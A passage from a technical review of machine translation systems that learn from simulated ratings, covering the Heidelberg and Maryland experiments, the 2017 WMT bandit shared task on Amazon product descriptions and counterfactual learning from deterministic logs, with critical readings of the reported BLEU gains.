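Their simulated rater used GLEU, a relative of BLEU that Google researchers had designed for scoring single sentences. GLEU counts all the matching word sequences of up to, say, four words and divides by the number of sequences in the output (precision) or in the reference (recall), whichever gives the lower score. For the output "the cat sat on the mat" and the reference "the cat is on the mat", nine of the 18 sequences in each sentence match, so the score is 0.5. The output "the cat" has perfect precision, but its recall is only 3/18, so it scores 0.17. GLEU therefore needs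 no brevity penalty, and a sentence with no matching four-word sequence doesn't automatically get zero.

The network's vocabulary contained only 30,000 words, and the new domains had many others. Kreutzer and colleagues tried two ways of handling them. The first replaced each unknown word in the output with a dictionary translation of the corresponding source word, or with the source word itself, which works well for names. The second split rare words into pieces, so that the system could in principle spell out any word, though it occasionally produced words that don't exist.

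| Domain and vocabulary | Before | Ratings only | Ratings with average-reward baseline | Tuned on references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, whole words | 28.00 | 30.45 | 31.47 | 33.19 |
| News, word pieces | 27.20 | 30.09 | 31.28 | 33.31 |
| TED, whole words | 24.59 | 29.77 | 30.44 | 35.57 |
| TED, word pieces | 24.35 | 28.54 | 30.24 | 36.23 |

The largest gains were 4.08 points on news and 5.89 on TED talks, both with word pieces and the average-reward baseline. The baseline, which only requires keeping a running average, accounted for 0.7 to 1.7 points of the gain, with a mean of about one.

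Ratings closed about two thirds of the gap on news and half of it on TED talks. A network trained only on 40,000 news references, with no parliamentary data, reached 23 BLEU, compared with 31 for the pre-trained system with ratings. On TED talks, a network trained only on the 153,000 references reached about 33 BLEU, outperforming the pre-trained system with ratings. Ratings are therefore most useful where references are scarce or don't exist.

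Kreutzer and colleagues present these gains as much larger than those of the log-linear systems, whose best result they give as 0.82 points. This overstates the difference, because that figure comes from the setup with the large feature set, and re-ranking had gained up to 1.75 points. The statistical systems also had less to learn, because they started with a language model built from news text. Without the baseline, the neural systems closed 47 to 48% of the gap on news, almost exactly the same share as in the first statistical experiment, so the clearer advance came from the baseline.

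The best runs still used far more ratings than most users would supply. On news, the best run used 755,000 ratings, about 19 per sentence, while tuning on references took only four passes through the data. Users of a real application would rarely rate 19 different translations of the same sentence. On TED talks, the best run used 742,000 ratings, about five per sentence.

### Less forgetting of the old domain

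A system that adapts to a new kind of text usually gets worse at the old one. Kreutzer and colleagues measured this by retesting the adapted systems on parliamentary debates. The system with word pieces scored 31.81 before adaptation, 27.14 after tuning on news references, and 23.39 after tuning on TED references. It lost less when it learned from ratings with the baseline, scoring 29.88 after adapting to news and 29.84 after adapting to TED.

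The system forgot less when tuned on ratings than on references, partly because ratings changed it less. But it also forgot less for each point it gained. On TED talks, it lost 0.71 points on the old domain for every point gained on the new one when tuned on references, and 0.33 when tuned on ratings. On news the figures were 0.76 and 0.47. This is probably because a system tuned on ratings learns from its own translations, so it only makes wording it already produces more or less likely. A reference can contain wording to which the system gives almost no probability, and raising that probability takes large changes to the network. Less forgetting is an advantage for a company that wants to use one system for several kinds of text.

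### Why pairwise feedback worked less well

Training on pairwise preferences had been the fastest method for log-linear systems, and in one setup the best. In the neural systems, it raised scores by at most 1.79 points on news, and the improvements of 0.20 to 0.26 points on TED talks were not significant.

The most probable cause is that the neural system could reverse its ranking at only one position in the second translation, so it learned little from the pairs. The learning rates fit this explanation. In the log-linear experiment with the large feature set, the pairwise method worked best with a learning rate ten times that of the expected-reward method. In the neural experiments, its best learning rate was a tenth of the expected-reward method's on news and a hundredth on TED talks. The TED systems also reached their best development score after 9,000 to 69,000 pairs, less than half a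 pass through the data. They had barely changed by then, with scores on parliamentary debates within 0.04 points of where they started.

On news, however, learning from preferences gained 1.79 points with only 8,000 pairs, a number that paid raters could supply. The expected-reward method without the baseline needed 543,000 ratings to gain 2.89 points. Preferences worked almost as well when the rater reported only which translation was better, not by how much, with a gain of 1.72 points instead of 1.79 when using word pieces. The experiment is therefore poor evidence against preferences as a form of feedback, even though one way of choosing the pairs failed on TED talks.

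### Three models of an imperfect rater

In all the experiments so far, the rater reported exactly the score the learner was supposed to raise. But human raters use a few round numbers, disagree with one another and can be too harsh or too lenient. Nguyen and colleagues simulated each of these faults. They treated sentence-BLEU as the true quality s that an ideal expert would assign, and gave the learner a distorted version of it.

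The first distortion is granularity. With a whole number g, the rater reports

round(g·s) / g

which allows g + 1 different values. If s is 0.38 and g is 5, then g·s is 1.9, which rounds to 2, and the rater reports 0.4. If g is 1, the rater can only report 0 or 1, and 0.38 becomes 0. Since most translations in the experiment scored below 0.5, a yes-or-no rater of this kind rejects most of them, including many that are above average.

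Variance is the random scatter of ratings around the true score. The rater draws its report from a normal distribution with mean s and variance λσ(s)². On a scale of 0 to 100, the standard deviation σ(s) is

0.64s − 0.02 for s below 50, and 67 − 0.67s otherwise.

Nguyen and colleagues fitted these two lines to ratings of 7,200 translated sentences. Several workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site had rated each sentence. Raters mostly agreed about terrible and excellent translations and differed widely about the rest. At a mean rating of 50, the standard deviation is 33.5 points. The multiplier λ scales the variance, and λ = 1 reproduces the variance of the crowd's ratings.

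This is a lot of noise. Suppose two translations have true scores of 30 and 45, and their ratings have standard deviations of 19 and 29. The difference between the ratings then has a standard deviation of about 35, more than twice the true difference of 15, so the worse translation will get the higher rating about a third of the time.

Skew models raters who are consistently harsh or lenient. It turns a score s between 0 and 1 into s^ρ. An exponent above 1 makes the rater harsh, and at ρ = 4 a score of 0.3 becomes 0.0081. An exponent below 1 makes the rater lenient, and at ρ = 0.25 the same score becomes 0.74. Skew changes the distances between the translations' scores while preserving their order.

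| True score | Six values (g = 5) | Yes or no (g = 1) | Middle two thirds of ratings (λ = 1) | Harsh (ρ = 4) | Lenient (ρ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.0005 | 0.62 |
| 0.38 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.14 to 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.58 to 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.93 |

Only the variance model is based on data, and those data match the rating task loosely. The crowd workers compared each translation with a reference, whereas a user of a translation system has only the source, which they may not be able to read. Nguyen and colleagues also used these non-expert ratings to model the variance of expert ratings. They applied the fitted model to sentence-BLEU, although a BLEU score of 38 doesn't mean the same as a human rating of 38.

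A more serious limitation, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the noise depends only on the true score, not on the sentence. The errors in different ratings are independent, so they cancel out over thousands of ratings. Errors that follow a pattern, such as low marks for long sentences or unfamiliar technical terms, would not cancel out. The skew model does include a systematic error, but it is the same for every sentence and never makes a worse translation look better.

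### Gains without noise

Nguyen and colleagues used their actor-critic algorithm to translate TED talks from German and Chinese into English. After supervised training, the system translated about 165,000 sentences from each language once and received one score per translation. This is closer to real use than the Heidelberg experiments, which made repeated passes over the data.

The researchers measured progress in two ways. The first was the average sentence-BLEU of the translations the system sampled during the rating phase, always computed from the undistorted scores. The second was ordinary BLEU on talks the system had never seen, with the system choosing its most probable word at each step. For comparison, they trained the same pre-trained systems for one pass over the same sentences with the reference translations visible. They repeated everything with systems pre-trained for only one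 pass over the supervised data instead of about ten.

| Pre-trained system | Rated sentences: gain from ratings | Rated sentences: gain from references | Unseen talks: gain from ratings | Unseen talks: gain from references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, full | 2.82 | 0.07 | 1.82 | 1.48 |
| Chinese, full | 1.08 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| German, one pass | 7.07 | 2.94 | 1.61 | 3.94 |
| Chinese, one pass | 3.60 | 1.11 | 0.92 | 2.31 |

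On the rated sentences, scores seem far more useful than references, which would be surprising if it were true in general. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the fully trained system had reached its capacity, and that ratings helped because they trained it directly on the measure used to test it. A simpler explanation is that the references added little because the system had already seen most of them. According to a footnote in the paper, more than 95% of the sentences in the rating phase were also in the supervised training data, and the fully trained system had seen their references about ten times.

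The measure also favours ratings because it scores random draws. A system can improve its average score by concentrating probability on the words that were already most likely, without changing its most probable translation. The weakly trained German system fits this pattern. Ratings improved its random draws by 7.07 points but its translations of unseen talks by only 1.61, while references improved those translations by 3.94.

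The results on unseen talks are therefore the better evidence. Ratings helped in all four cases, by 0.86 to 1.82 points. References helped more in three of the four, as expected. The exception was the fully trained German system, possibly in part because its references were mostly old.

With five passes through the rated sentences instead of one, the gains on those sentences rose to 6.73 points for German and 4.56 for Chinese. This shows that the algorithm can keep improving its translations of the same sentences without seeing a correct answer, but it isn't evidence that the improvement carries over to new sentences.

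### Gains with noisy ratings

Rounding the scores to a coarser scale reduced the gain only slightly. With six or more possible values, the gain on the rated sentences was the same as with exact scores, so rounding to a five- or six-point scale would lose almost nothing. The gain shrank steadily with fewer values, but the systems still improved by at least a point when the only scores were 0 and 1.

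Variance did the most harm. The systems lost nothing at about a fifth of the crowd's variance. At the full human level they lost about 30% of the gain, leaving improvements of about two points for German and three quarters of a point for Chinese. Even at five times the human variance, they improved slightly. The paper's introduction describes the results under realistic noise as not significantly worse than without noise, which is hard to reconcile with a 30% loss. Still, that loss is surprisingly small for ratings that would put two translations in the wrong order so often.

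The method still works with such noise because random errors that average to zero don't bias the updates. But the system needs more ratings to make the same progress, and Nguyen and colleagues kept the number of ratings fixed.

Skew in the ratings mattered little unless it was extreme. For most exponents, the systems kept at least 90% of the gain. Lenient raters did not affect the gain for Chinese and reduced it by 7% for German. Only the harshest raters, with ρ = 4, reduced it severely, by as much as 35% for Chinese. At that level, nearly all ordinary translations score close to zero, so the system can barely distinguish mediocre translations from bad ones.

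The critic may have made this worse. Nguyen and colleagues trained it in advance on undistorted scores, so at the start of the rating phase it would, for example, predict 0.3 for a translation that the harsh rater scored 0.0081. Almost every translation would then score below the critic's prediction until the critic adjusted.

The pattern was similar on unseen talks, with losses when the scores were very coarse, very harsh or very noisy. But Nguyen and colleagues varied one fault at a time. A real five-star rating is coarse, noisy and possibly skewed at once, and these experiments don't test how the faults combine.

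### Whether the reward causes the gains

Later researchers questioned whether such gains come from the reward. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) raised a German-English system from 30.31 to 30.73 BLEU with an informative reward, and to 30.72 with a constant reward of 1 for every output. They suspected that training had mainly made the system's most probable words even more probable. In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) found no notable gain from a constant reward. With one scored translation per sentence, informative rewards gained up to 4.5 points in a new domain, but only about half a point on the data the system had already trained on. The objection therefore casts more doubt on the results of Nguyen and colleagues, whose systems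 were trained and tested on TED talks, than on the larger gains from adapting systems trained on parliamentary text to news and talks.

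## The 2017 Amazon shared task on product descriptions

In spring 2017, Amazon and Heidelberg University ran a competition in which translation systems had to learn while translating. Each system translated 1,297,974 German sentences about products into English, one at a time, and every translation counted towards the result, including those made before the system had learned anything. The text was real commercial data, but the feedback was simulated with sentence-BLEU scores. The best learner earned 7% more reward than the same neural system without learning, but ranked below a system that did not use the scores.

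### The service and its data

Sokolov and colleagues hosted the task on Amazon's cloud. The service sent a sentence, waited for one translation, and returned a score between 0 and 1 before sending the next sentence. Teams could go through a separate set of 40,000 practice sentences several times. WMT's timetable left at most a month between the start of the main phase and the announcement of results, or about two seconds per sentence, and several runs did not finish.

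Amazon drew the data from machine-translated product descriptions that human post-editors had corrected. The editors followed rules meant to help shoppers. They rewrote clumsy phrases, expanded unusual abbreviations and removed irrelevant details, so the corrected text was often not a literal translation. For the German "brenndauer: mindestens 40 stunden", the reference was "40 hour minimum burn time". A system that answered "burn time: at least 40 hours" would have been correct but scored only 0.024 under the organisers' formula.

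About half of the data came from the opposite direction, where the editors had corrected German translations of English descriptions. The organisers swapped the two sides so that the original English served as the reference. Nobody had checked that English for quality. For example, the reference for "für starke, glänzende nägel" (for strong, shiny nails) was "great for strengthen your nails and enhance shine". Sokolov and colleagues included this half to test how well the algorithms handled noise.

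About 6% of the German words in the product data did not appear in the systems' training data, which consisted of parliamentary debates, news, web pages and press releases. This was after the organisers had removed sentences with more than one number. Many of the unknown words were product codes and brand names. The product sentences were also shorter, averaging 6.6 words against 23 in the training data. Sentence-BLEU scores can drop sharply on short sentences, because a single different word can break every four-word match.

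### Three ways to keep score

The main measure was cumulative reward, the sum of all the scores a system received. It reflects how well a system balances exploration and exploitation only when the competing systems start at the same quality. In this task each team brought its own translation system, and one that starts well and never learns can collect more reward than one that starts badly and improves a great deal. The system that never learns also loses no reward by trying out inferior translations.

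Regret compares a system with an oracle, a system trained on the hidden references. After K sentences, it is

R = (1/K) Σ [r(y\*ₖ) − r(yₖ)]

where y\*ₖ is the oracle's translation of sentence k and yₖ the system's own. At the end of the run, this is just the oracle's average reward minus the system's, so it ranks the systems exactly as cumulative reward does. The useful part is the curve. A static system's regret stays roughly level, while a learner's falls. (It goes on falling for a while after learning stops, because the poor early rounds weigh less and less in the average.)

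For the remaining measure, the organisers placed the same 4,000 sentences at the start of the sequence and at eleven later points, and compared the scores at each. The total of 1,297,974 sentences includes these repeats. The learners were still exploring when they translated the repeated sentences, so even these scores did not accurately measure how well a finished system could translate.

### The results

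The organisers published totals for the runs that finished. Dividing by the number of sentences gives the average score.

| System | Learned from | Total reward | Average per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| German source, copied unchanged | nothing | 64,482 | 0.050 |
| Statistical, static | older data only | 229,622 | 0.177 |
| Statistical, expected reward (Adam) | scores | 225,535 | 0.174 |
| Statistical, expected reward (Adadelta) | scores | 214,399 | 0.165 |
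| Statistical, random weight changes | scores | 208,465 | 0.161 |
| Statistical oracle | product references | 499,578 | 0.385 |
| Neural, static | older data only | 222,066 | 0.171 |
| Neural, expected reward | scores | 237,663 | 0.183 |
| Neural, expected reward with average-reward baseline | scores | 212,703 | 0.164 |
| Neural with whole words, expected reward | scores | 115,098 | 0.089 |
| Winner of the 2016 news translation task | older data only | 139,668 | 0.108 |
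| Maryland, adapted by data selection | older data, chosen to resemble product text | 248,333 | 0.191 |
| Neural oracle | product references | 780,580 | 0.601 |

Adam and Adadelta are standard methods for adjusting the learning rate automatically. The system with random weight changes added noise to its weights before each sentence, sent the best translation under the altered weights and used the score to judge whether the change had helped.

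The neural bandit learner gained 0.012 per sentence over its static baseline. That is less than 3% of the distance to the neural oracle, whereas simulated ratings had closed about two thirds of the gap on news. But the comparison puts the learner at a disadvantage. The oracle had trained on the references for the same sentences it then translated, so part of its 0.60 is probably memorization, and the learner's average includes all its early attempts.

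Sokolov and colleagues conclude that both their statistical (SMT) and neural (NMT) machine translation learners "could outperform their static SMT and NMT baselines". The totals contradict this for the statistical learners, all three of which finished below the static system, by 2%, 7% and 9%. A learner could start badly, overtake its baseline late and still have the lower total, but the organisers name only the neural learner as catching up on the repeated sentences. Kreutzer, one of the organisers, repeated the claim in her thesis alongside the same totals.

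The statistical learners had little room to improve because they could adjust only 14 weights, which set how much each component of the system counts. Adjusting these weights could not add an English translation for an unknown German word. The statistical oracle did much better because it could learn new words and phrases from the references.

Even the neural learner's success depends on the measure. On the repeated sentences, it caught up with the static systems in average sentence-BLEU, but the static systems stayed ahead throughout in ordinary BLEU. At times a learner's sentence-level average rose while its BLEU fell. The organisers attribute this to the mismatch between the two scores and argue that sentence-BLEU is the right test, since the systems were learning to raise it. A three-word title counts as much as a 25-word description in the sentence average, whereas ordinary BLEU gives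 long sentences more weight. A learner could therefore raise its sentence average by getting better at titles even as it got worse at descriptions. It is hard to say whether titles or descriptions would matter more to a shopper.

### The baseline that stopped helping

Subtracting the average reward had added about one BLEU point in the earlier neural experiments. Here it lowered the total by 10%, to less than the static system's total, and the organisers do not explain why.

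The measure may be one cause. Without a baseline, every positive score reinforces the translation just drawn, so the system soon concentrates its probability on a few safe translations and its random draws get better. With the baseline, about half of the updates push probability away from the translation just drawn, so the system probably explores for longer. Longer exploration helps if the system is tested after training, but hurts if it is scored on each translation it tries. Concentration can't fully explain the result, however, because by itself it would only bring the draws up to roughly the level of the static system's output. The better learner had presumably also learned something about product text.

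The Heidelberg researchers also limited exploration directly. They divided the network's word scores by a temperature before turning them into probabilities, and a low temperature makes the most probable word almost certain to be chosen. After 700,000 sentences, they multiplied the temperature by 0.99 at every step and reduced the learning rate even faster. By this formula, the temperature falls below 0.01 within 500 sentences. Their system, the best bandit learner in the competition, was therefore static for the last 46% of the sequence.

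### Maryland's winning entry

The team with the highest total did not use the scores to train its translation system. Sharaf, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *The UMD Neural Machine Translation Systems at WMT17 Bandit Learning Task*, started from 4.5 million general sentence pairs and looked for those that most resembled product descriptions. They trained one language model on German product sentences and another on the general text. A language model assigns probabilities to sentences, and its cross-entropy H(s) is low when it finds a sentence s predictable. The team ranked every general sentence by

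H\_product(s) − H\_general(s)

and trained on those with the lowest values, which look more like product text than like ordinary text.

Training on the best 30% of the data gave an average score of 20.16 on the practice sentences (on a scale of 0 to 100), compared with 18.70 for training on all of it. This gain of about 1.5 points was larger than the bandit learner's gain from its scores.

This required German product text in advance, which Sharaf and colleagues admit is a strong assumption. They describe it as needing 40,000 sentences, but their best system used 200,000. Since the practice set had only 40,000, most of those must have come from the stream that the systems later translated. The team saw no translations or references this way. A shop translating its catalogue would already have the German text, so the assumption seems fair for this use, though not for a service that translates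 whatever its users type.

Maryland's official entry scored lower than its best system because it mixed six variants. The team couldn't run them all separately on the main service, so it picked one at random for each sentence. The variants scored between 18.07 and 20.13, and their mean of 19.13 matches the official total. They were three models, each run with and without beam search, which keeps several partial translations as it goes instead of committing to one word at a time. One of the models had not been adapted to product text, and it scored 18.65 with beam search. An ordinary, well-built neural system therefore beat every system that learned from the scores and finished its run, the best of which averaged 18.3.

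Maryland also entered systems trained with advantage actor-critic, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom were on the team. Before learning began, the team trained the critic on 320,000 scored translations from the practice service. It used a temperature of ⅔ to restrain exploration. Even so, switching to random draws initially lowered scores on the practice data by about 3 points, and the system needed about 40,000 sentences to recover. In the main phase, the system sent some translations in the wrong order because of a programming error, and scores were close to zero at some of the test points. The task is therefore very weak evidence of how well actor-critic learning works on product text.

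### LIMSI's negative result

The remaining team, from the LIMSI laboratory near Paris, tried to limit the risk of learning by keeping the original system in reserve. Wisniewski (2017), in *LIMSI Submission for WMT’17 Shared Task on Bandit Learning*, trained a linear model to predict the score of a translation from 32 features. An adapted system then searched for the translation with the highest predicted score. For each sentence, a bandit algorithm called UCB1 chose between this system and the original one by picking whichever had the higher value of

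x̄ⱼ + √(2 log t / nⱼ)

Here x̄ⱼ is the average reward of system j so far, nⱼ is the number of times the algorithm has chosen it, and t is the number of rounds. The square root is a bonus that shrinks as the algorithm uses a system more, so the algorithm retries a bad system only occasionally.

UCB1 correctly favored the original system, choosing it for 91% of the practice sentences, because the adapted system was much worse. The combination collected 6,534 points, while the original system alone collected 6,970. If the original earned its usual average whenever UCB1 chose it, the adapted system averaged only about 0.06, not much more than copying the German earned in the main phase. Two variants, one with more exploration and one that ignored uninformative scores, also scored lower than the original system alone. Wisniewski couldn't finish the main sequence because it was too large.

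He suggests that a few adjustable weights gave too little flexibility, that exploration was inefficient and that the predictions were too inaccurate. The last point is plausible because the mean squared error was about 0.06, or a typical error of 0.24, while the original system's average score was 0.17.

The scores were erratic. LIMSI's system translated "einfach genial und absolut cool !" as "simply brilliant and totally cool !" and received 0.0086, exactly the score for matching two of the six tokens and no word pair. A product code that the system copied unchanged received 1. For "schwarz gr.xxl / xxxl", the output "black gr.xxl / xxxl" scored 0.036 against the reference "black, size xxl/xxxl". Translating the abbreviation, to give "black size xxl / xxxl", would have raised the score to 0.58. A linear model of general features, such as the number of words and the fluency of the output,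 cannot predict such a jump.

### Learning in a single pass

A shortage of ratings does not fully explain the small gains. The neural learner used about 700,000 scores before it stopped learning, nearly as many as the 755,000 with which Kreutzer and colleagues had gained four BLEU points on news. A single pass does not rule out progress either, since Nguyen and colleagues had improved their systems with one pass over far fewer sentences. But both groups measured BLEU with exploration switched off, and Kreutzer and colleagues could use references to pick the best version of their system. The shared task allowed neither, and scoring against its references often penalised correct translations.

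According to the organisers, most of the learning took place in the first 100,000 rounds. That is encouraging for a large website, but many early users would read experimental translations. Kreutzer concluded that exploration could drive away a company's customers, and she later switched to learning from stored feedback. The organisers wanted to offer that option in a future edition of the task.

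The bandit task seems not to have been run again. It is missing from the programme of WMT (2018), from the list for 2020 on Machine Translate's *WMT20* page and from the tasks of WMT (2026). Its closest successor was a 2020 task on systems that keep learning as new documents arrive, described in *Findings of the First Shared Task on Lifelong Learning Machine Translation* (Barrault, Biesialska and colleagues, 2020). A system could ask a simulated user for the correct translation of a sentence but incurred a penalty for asking, so the feedback was a reference translation rather than a rating. The paper reports results only for the organisers' own baselines.

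Two later papers returned to LIMSI's idea of choosing between finished systems. *Machine Translation System Selection from Bandit Feedback* (2020) used simulated scores. *Online Learning Meets Machine Translation Evaluation* (2021) learned how much weight to give each system in a group, using human assessments where they were available.

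## Learning from logs of past translations and ratings

In the experiments described so far, the system learned from each score as soon as it arrived. A company can instead store source sentences, translations and ratings in a log and train a new system on the log later. This is called counterfactual or off-policy learning, because the log contains ratings of the old system's translations and the company wants to know how the new system's translations would have been rated. In *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) used this method to improve a statistical translation system by up to 2 BLEU points. Their simulated log contained only the old system's most probable translation of each sentence, which in theory should not have been enough.

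### Why companies prefer to learn offline

A system that updates itself while people use it can get worse without anyone noticing, as Lawrence (2018) points out in *Response-Based and Counterfactual Learning for Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks in NLP*. Some users may also give false ratings on purpose. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post offensive messages within a day of its release in 2016.

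Developers can use a log to train several candidate systems with different algorithms and learning rates, without showing users the output of a failed training run. They can then test all the candidates on held-out data and release one only if it beats the current system.

Offline learning still exposes users to experimental translations, some of them bad, if the old system sampled its translations at random, as the online algorithms do. Commercial systems therefore usually show only their most probable translation. Recording feedback on that translation alone is called deterministic logging. It protects users, but it removes the exploration that the standard method of learning from logs depends on.

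### Inverse propensity scoring

The standard method corrects for the old system's preferences. Let μ(y|x) be the probability that the old system gave to a translation, and p(y|x) the probability that the new system gives it. If the new system would produce a translation twice as often as the old one did, its reward should count twice. The estimated average reward of the new system, from a log of n translations, is therefore

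V = (1/n) Σ r(yₜ) · p(yₜ|xₜ) / μ(yₜ|xₜ)

The old system's probability μ(yₜ|xₜ) is called the propensity, and the method is called inverse propensity scoring because it divides by this number. For a single source sentence, averaging over the translations that the old system might have drawn gives

Σ μ(y|x) · r(y) p(y|x) / μ(y|x) = Σ p(y|x) r(y)

The old system's probabilities cancel out, leaving the new system's expected reward. This only works if the old system gave a nonzero probability to every translation the new system might produce.

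In the earlier example with three candidate translations, the old system drew A, B and C with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards were 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4. Suppose a new system has probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, which gives it an expected reward of 0.57. An entry for A in the log contributes 0.2 × 0.2/0.6, or about 0.07. An entry for B contributes 1.63 and one for C 0.4. Weighted by how often the old system drew each translation, these contributions average 0.57. The old system's expected reward was 0.37, so the company could learn that the new system is better without showing anyone the new system's translations. It would need a fairly large log, though, because the contributions vary a lot.

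Now suppose the old system always showed A, its most probable translation. Every entry in the log is then A, with a propensity of 1. The new system's estimate is 0.2 × 0.2/1 = 0.04, although its expected reward is still 0.57. B and C are missing from the log, so the formula in effect counts their rewards as zero. A system that always produced A would get an estimate of 0.2, five times as high, even though no system could do worse on this sentence.

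Lawrence and colleagues cite a 2008 result by John Langford and co-authors that learning from a log is impossible unless the system that produced it explored enough of the possible outputs. Deterministic logging seems to violate this condition completely.

### Propensity matching and its first failure

Lawrence and colleagues nevertheless started from the same formula. With every propensity equal to 1, it becomes

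(1/n) Σ r(yₜ) p(yₜ|xₜ)

Deterministic propensity matching multiplies the reward of each logged translation by the probability that the new system gives it. This objective is no longer an unbiased estimate of the expected reward, but a learning algorithm can still try to maximise it.

Suppose the log contains one translation for each of two different sentences, a good translation with a reward of 0.9 and a bad one with a reward of 0.1. If the new system gives them probabilities p₁ and p₂, the objective is (0.9 p₁ + 0.1 p₂)/2. It reaches its highest value, 0.5, when both probabilities are 1, so a system trained to maximize it learns the bad translation as thoroughly as the good one.

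In a companion paper, *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation: Degeneracies and Solutions*, Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017) prove that the same thing happens with any log in which all rewards are positive. Because the logged translations were the old system's first choices, a new system that reached this maximum would repeat the old system's output on every logged sentence.

Random sampling does not prevent this failure. In an example from Lawrence's thesis, the old system had drawn one translation with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.001. The first received a reward of 0.9 and the second 0.3. If the new system gives both a probability of 1, inverse propensity scoring estimates its average reward at 154.5, although the maximum reward is 1. Almost all of this comes from the worse translation, because the formula divides its reward by 0.001.

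### Reweighting and its failure

The second objective divides by the total probability that the new system gives to the logged translations:

Σ r(yₜ) p(yₜ|xₜ) / Σ p(yₜ|xₜ)

This is a weighted average of the logged rewards, with the new system's probabilities as the weights. In the two-translation example, it is (0.9 p₁ + 0.1 p₂)/(p₁ + p₂). When both probabilities are 1, it equals 0.5 as before, but lowering p₂ to 0 now raises it to 0.9.

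The gradient shows why. If V is the current value of the objective and wₜ is a logged translation's share of the total probability, the gradient is

Σ wₜ [r(yₜ) − V] ∇log p(yₜ|xₜ)

With reweighting, a logged translation becomes more probable only if its reward is above the current weighted average, so reweighting acts much like the average-reward baseline in online learning. It also reduces variance but introduces a bias that shrinks as the log grows.

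However, the reweighted objective also equals 0.9 when p₁ is 0.01 and p₂ is 0. Such a system would produce the good translation of the first sentence once in a hundred attempts, and its other 99 outputs would not affect the objective. In a longer log, the objective reaches its maximum when at least one translation with the top reward has some probability, however small, and all translations with lower rewards have none. If the top reward is 0.9, maximizing the objective means giving even a translation with a reward of 0.89 a probability of zero.

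The companion paper discusses two remedies. One is to stop training when the score on a validation set peaks, before the system gets close to such an extreme. This is simple, but when the system lowers the probability of a logged translation, early stopping doesn't control which other translations gain probability. An even worse translation that no user ever rated might become more likely.

### Adding a reward estimator

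The other remedy is a reward estimator, a model that learns from the logged ratings to predict the reward r̂(x,y) of any translation, including those that the old system never showed. Lawrence and colleagues added it to the reweighted objective and called the result doubly controlled:

(1/n) Σₜ { [r(yₜ) − c r̂(xₜ,yₜ)] p̄(yₜ|xₜ) + c Σ r̂(xₜ,y) p(y|xₜ) }

Here p̄(yₜ|xₜ) is the new system's probability for the logged translation, divided by the average of these probabilities over the log. The inner sum, over all candidate translations y of the sentence, is the new system's expected reward according to the estimator. It rises when probability moves to a translation with a high estimated reward that isn't in the log. The first part corrects the estimator where the true reward is known. It vanishes if the estimator is perfect and c is 1. If the estimator always predicts zero, only the reweighted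 objective remains.

The number c sets how much the objective relies on the estimator. Lawrence and colleagues tried c = 1 and the value of c that minimises variance, which they computed in the same way as for the control variates in online learning.

To continue the example, suppose the estimator predicts 0.8 for the good logged translation, 0.2 for the bad one and 0.5 for every other translation of either sentence. Suppose also that those other translations really would earn 0.5. With c = 1, the three objectives take these values:

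| Probabilities | Propensity matching | Reweighted | Doubly controlled | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ = 1, p₂ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| p₁ = 1, p₂ = 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| p₁ = 0.01, p₂ = 0 | 0.005 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The system in the middle row is the best, but only the doubly controlled objective ranks it clearly first. That objective's values in the last two rows are slightly too high, because p̄ gives the correction for the good translation more weight than the new system's probabilities justify.

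This solution works only as well as the estimator, which is trained on logged translations but must score unlogged ones. In the experiments, the estimator was a random forest (an average of several decision trees) that predicted sentence-BLEU from the translation system's own features. On held-out data for TED talks, its average prediction was within 0.7 points of the average true score, on a scale of 0 to 100, but its predictions for individual translations were off by an average of 15 points.

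### Experiments with simulated logs

Lawrence and colleagues tested the last two objectives on two domain adaptation tasks. One system translated 122,000 German sentences from TED talks into English, and another translated 30,000 French sentences from news commentary. A simulated rater scored each translation once using sentence-BLEU. The researchers then trained each system on its own log in repeated passes, and chose the stopping point and learning rate using validation data with reference translations.

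For comparison, they also created logs by drawing translations at random and learned from them with versions of the objectives that divide by the propensities. The table shows the gains in BLEU on test data. The TED system started at 22.76 and the news system at 25.27.

| Objective | TED, most probable translation logged | TED, random draws logged | News, most probable translation logged | News, random draws logged |
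|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Doubly controlled, c = 1 | 1.41 | 2.04 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| Doubly controlled, c from data | 2.02 | 2.09 | 1.13 | 0.95 |
| Tuned on references | 2.82 | 2.82 | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The best objective for deterministic logs closed 72% of the gap to reference tuning on TED talks and 40% on news. Computing c from the data helped on TED talks, where c averaged 1.35. On news, c never rose above 1.14, so the two doubly controlled versions were almost the same.

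Learning from logs took far fewer ratings than learning online. In the earlier online re-ranking experiment, a statistical system using the expected-reward method needed 3.8 million scores to gain about one BLEU point on news. Here a similar system gained slightly more from 30,000 scores, because it could reuse each stored score in every pass. The setups differ in other ways, but a company could plausibly collect 30,000 ratings, so this may be the most useful result of the experiment.

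Some of the gain on news may have had little to do with the ratings. Lawrence also treated 2,000 logged translations as references and tuned the system on them in the ordinary way. On news this gained 0.50 points, whether she picked the 2,000 translations with the highest scores or 2,000 at random. That gain was not statistically significant, but it was nearly half the gain from the best objective. On TED talks the same method gained nothing, so the main result on TED talks is better evidence that the system learned from the scores.

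Deterministic logs worked about as well as random ones. The only significant difference was on TED talks with c = 1, and computing c from the data removed it. Lawrence and colleagues conclude that deterministic logging is acceptable. This seems sound for systems like theirs, but finding no significant difference in two tasks does not show that there is none. The comparison would also understate the value of exploration if the old system's probabilities were so concentrated that most random draws were its first choice.

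### Predicting quality before release

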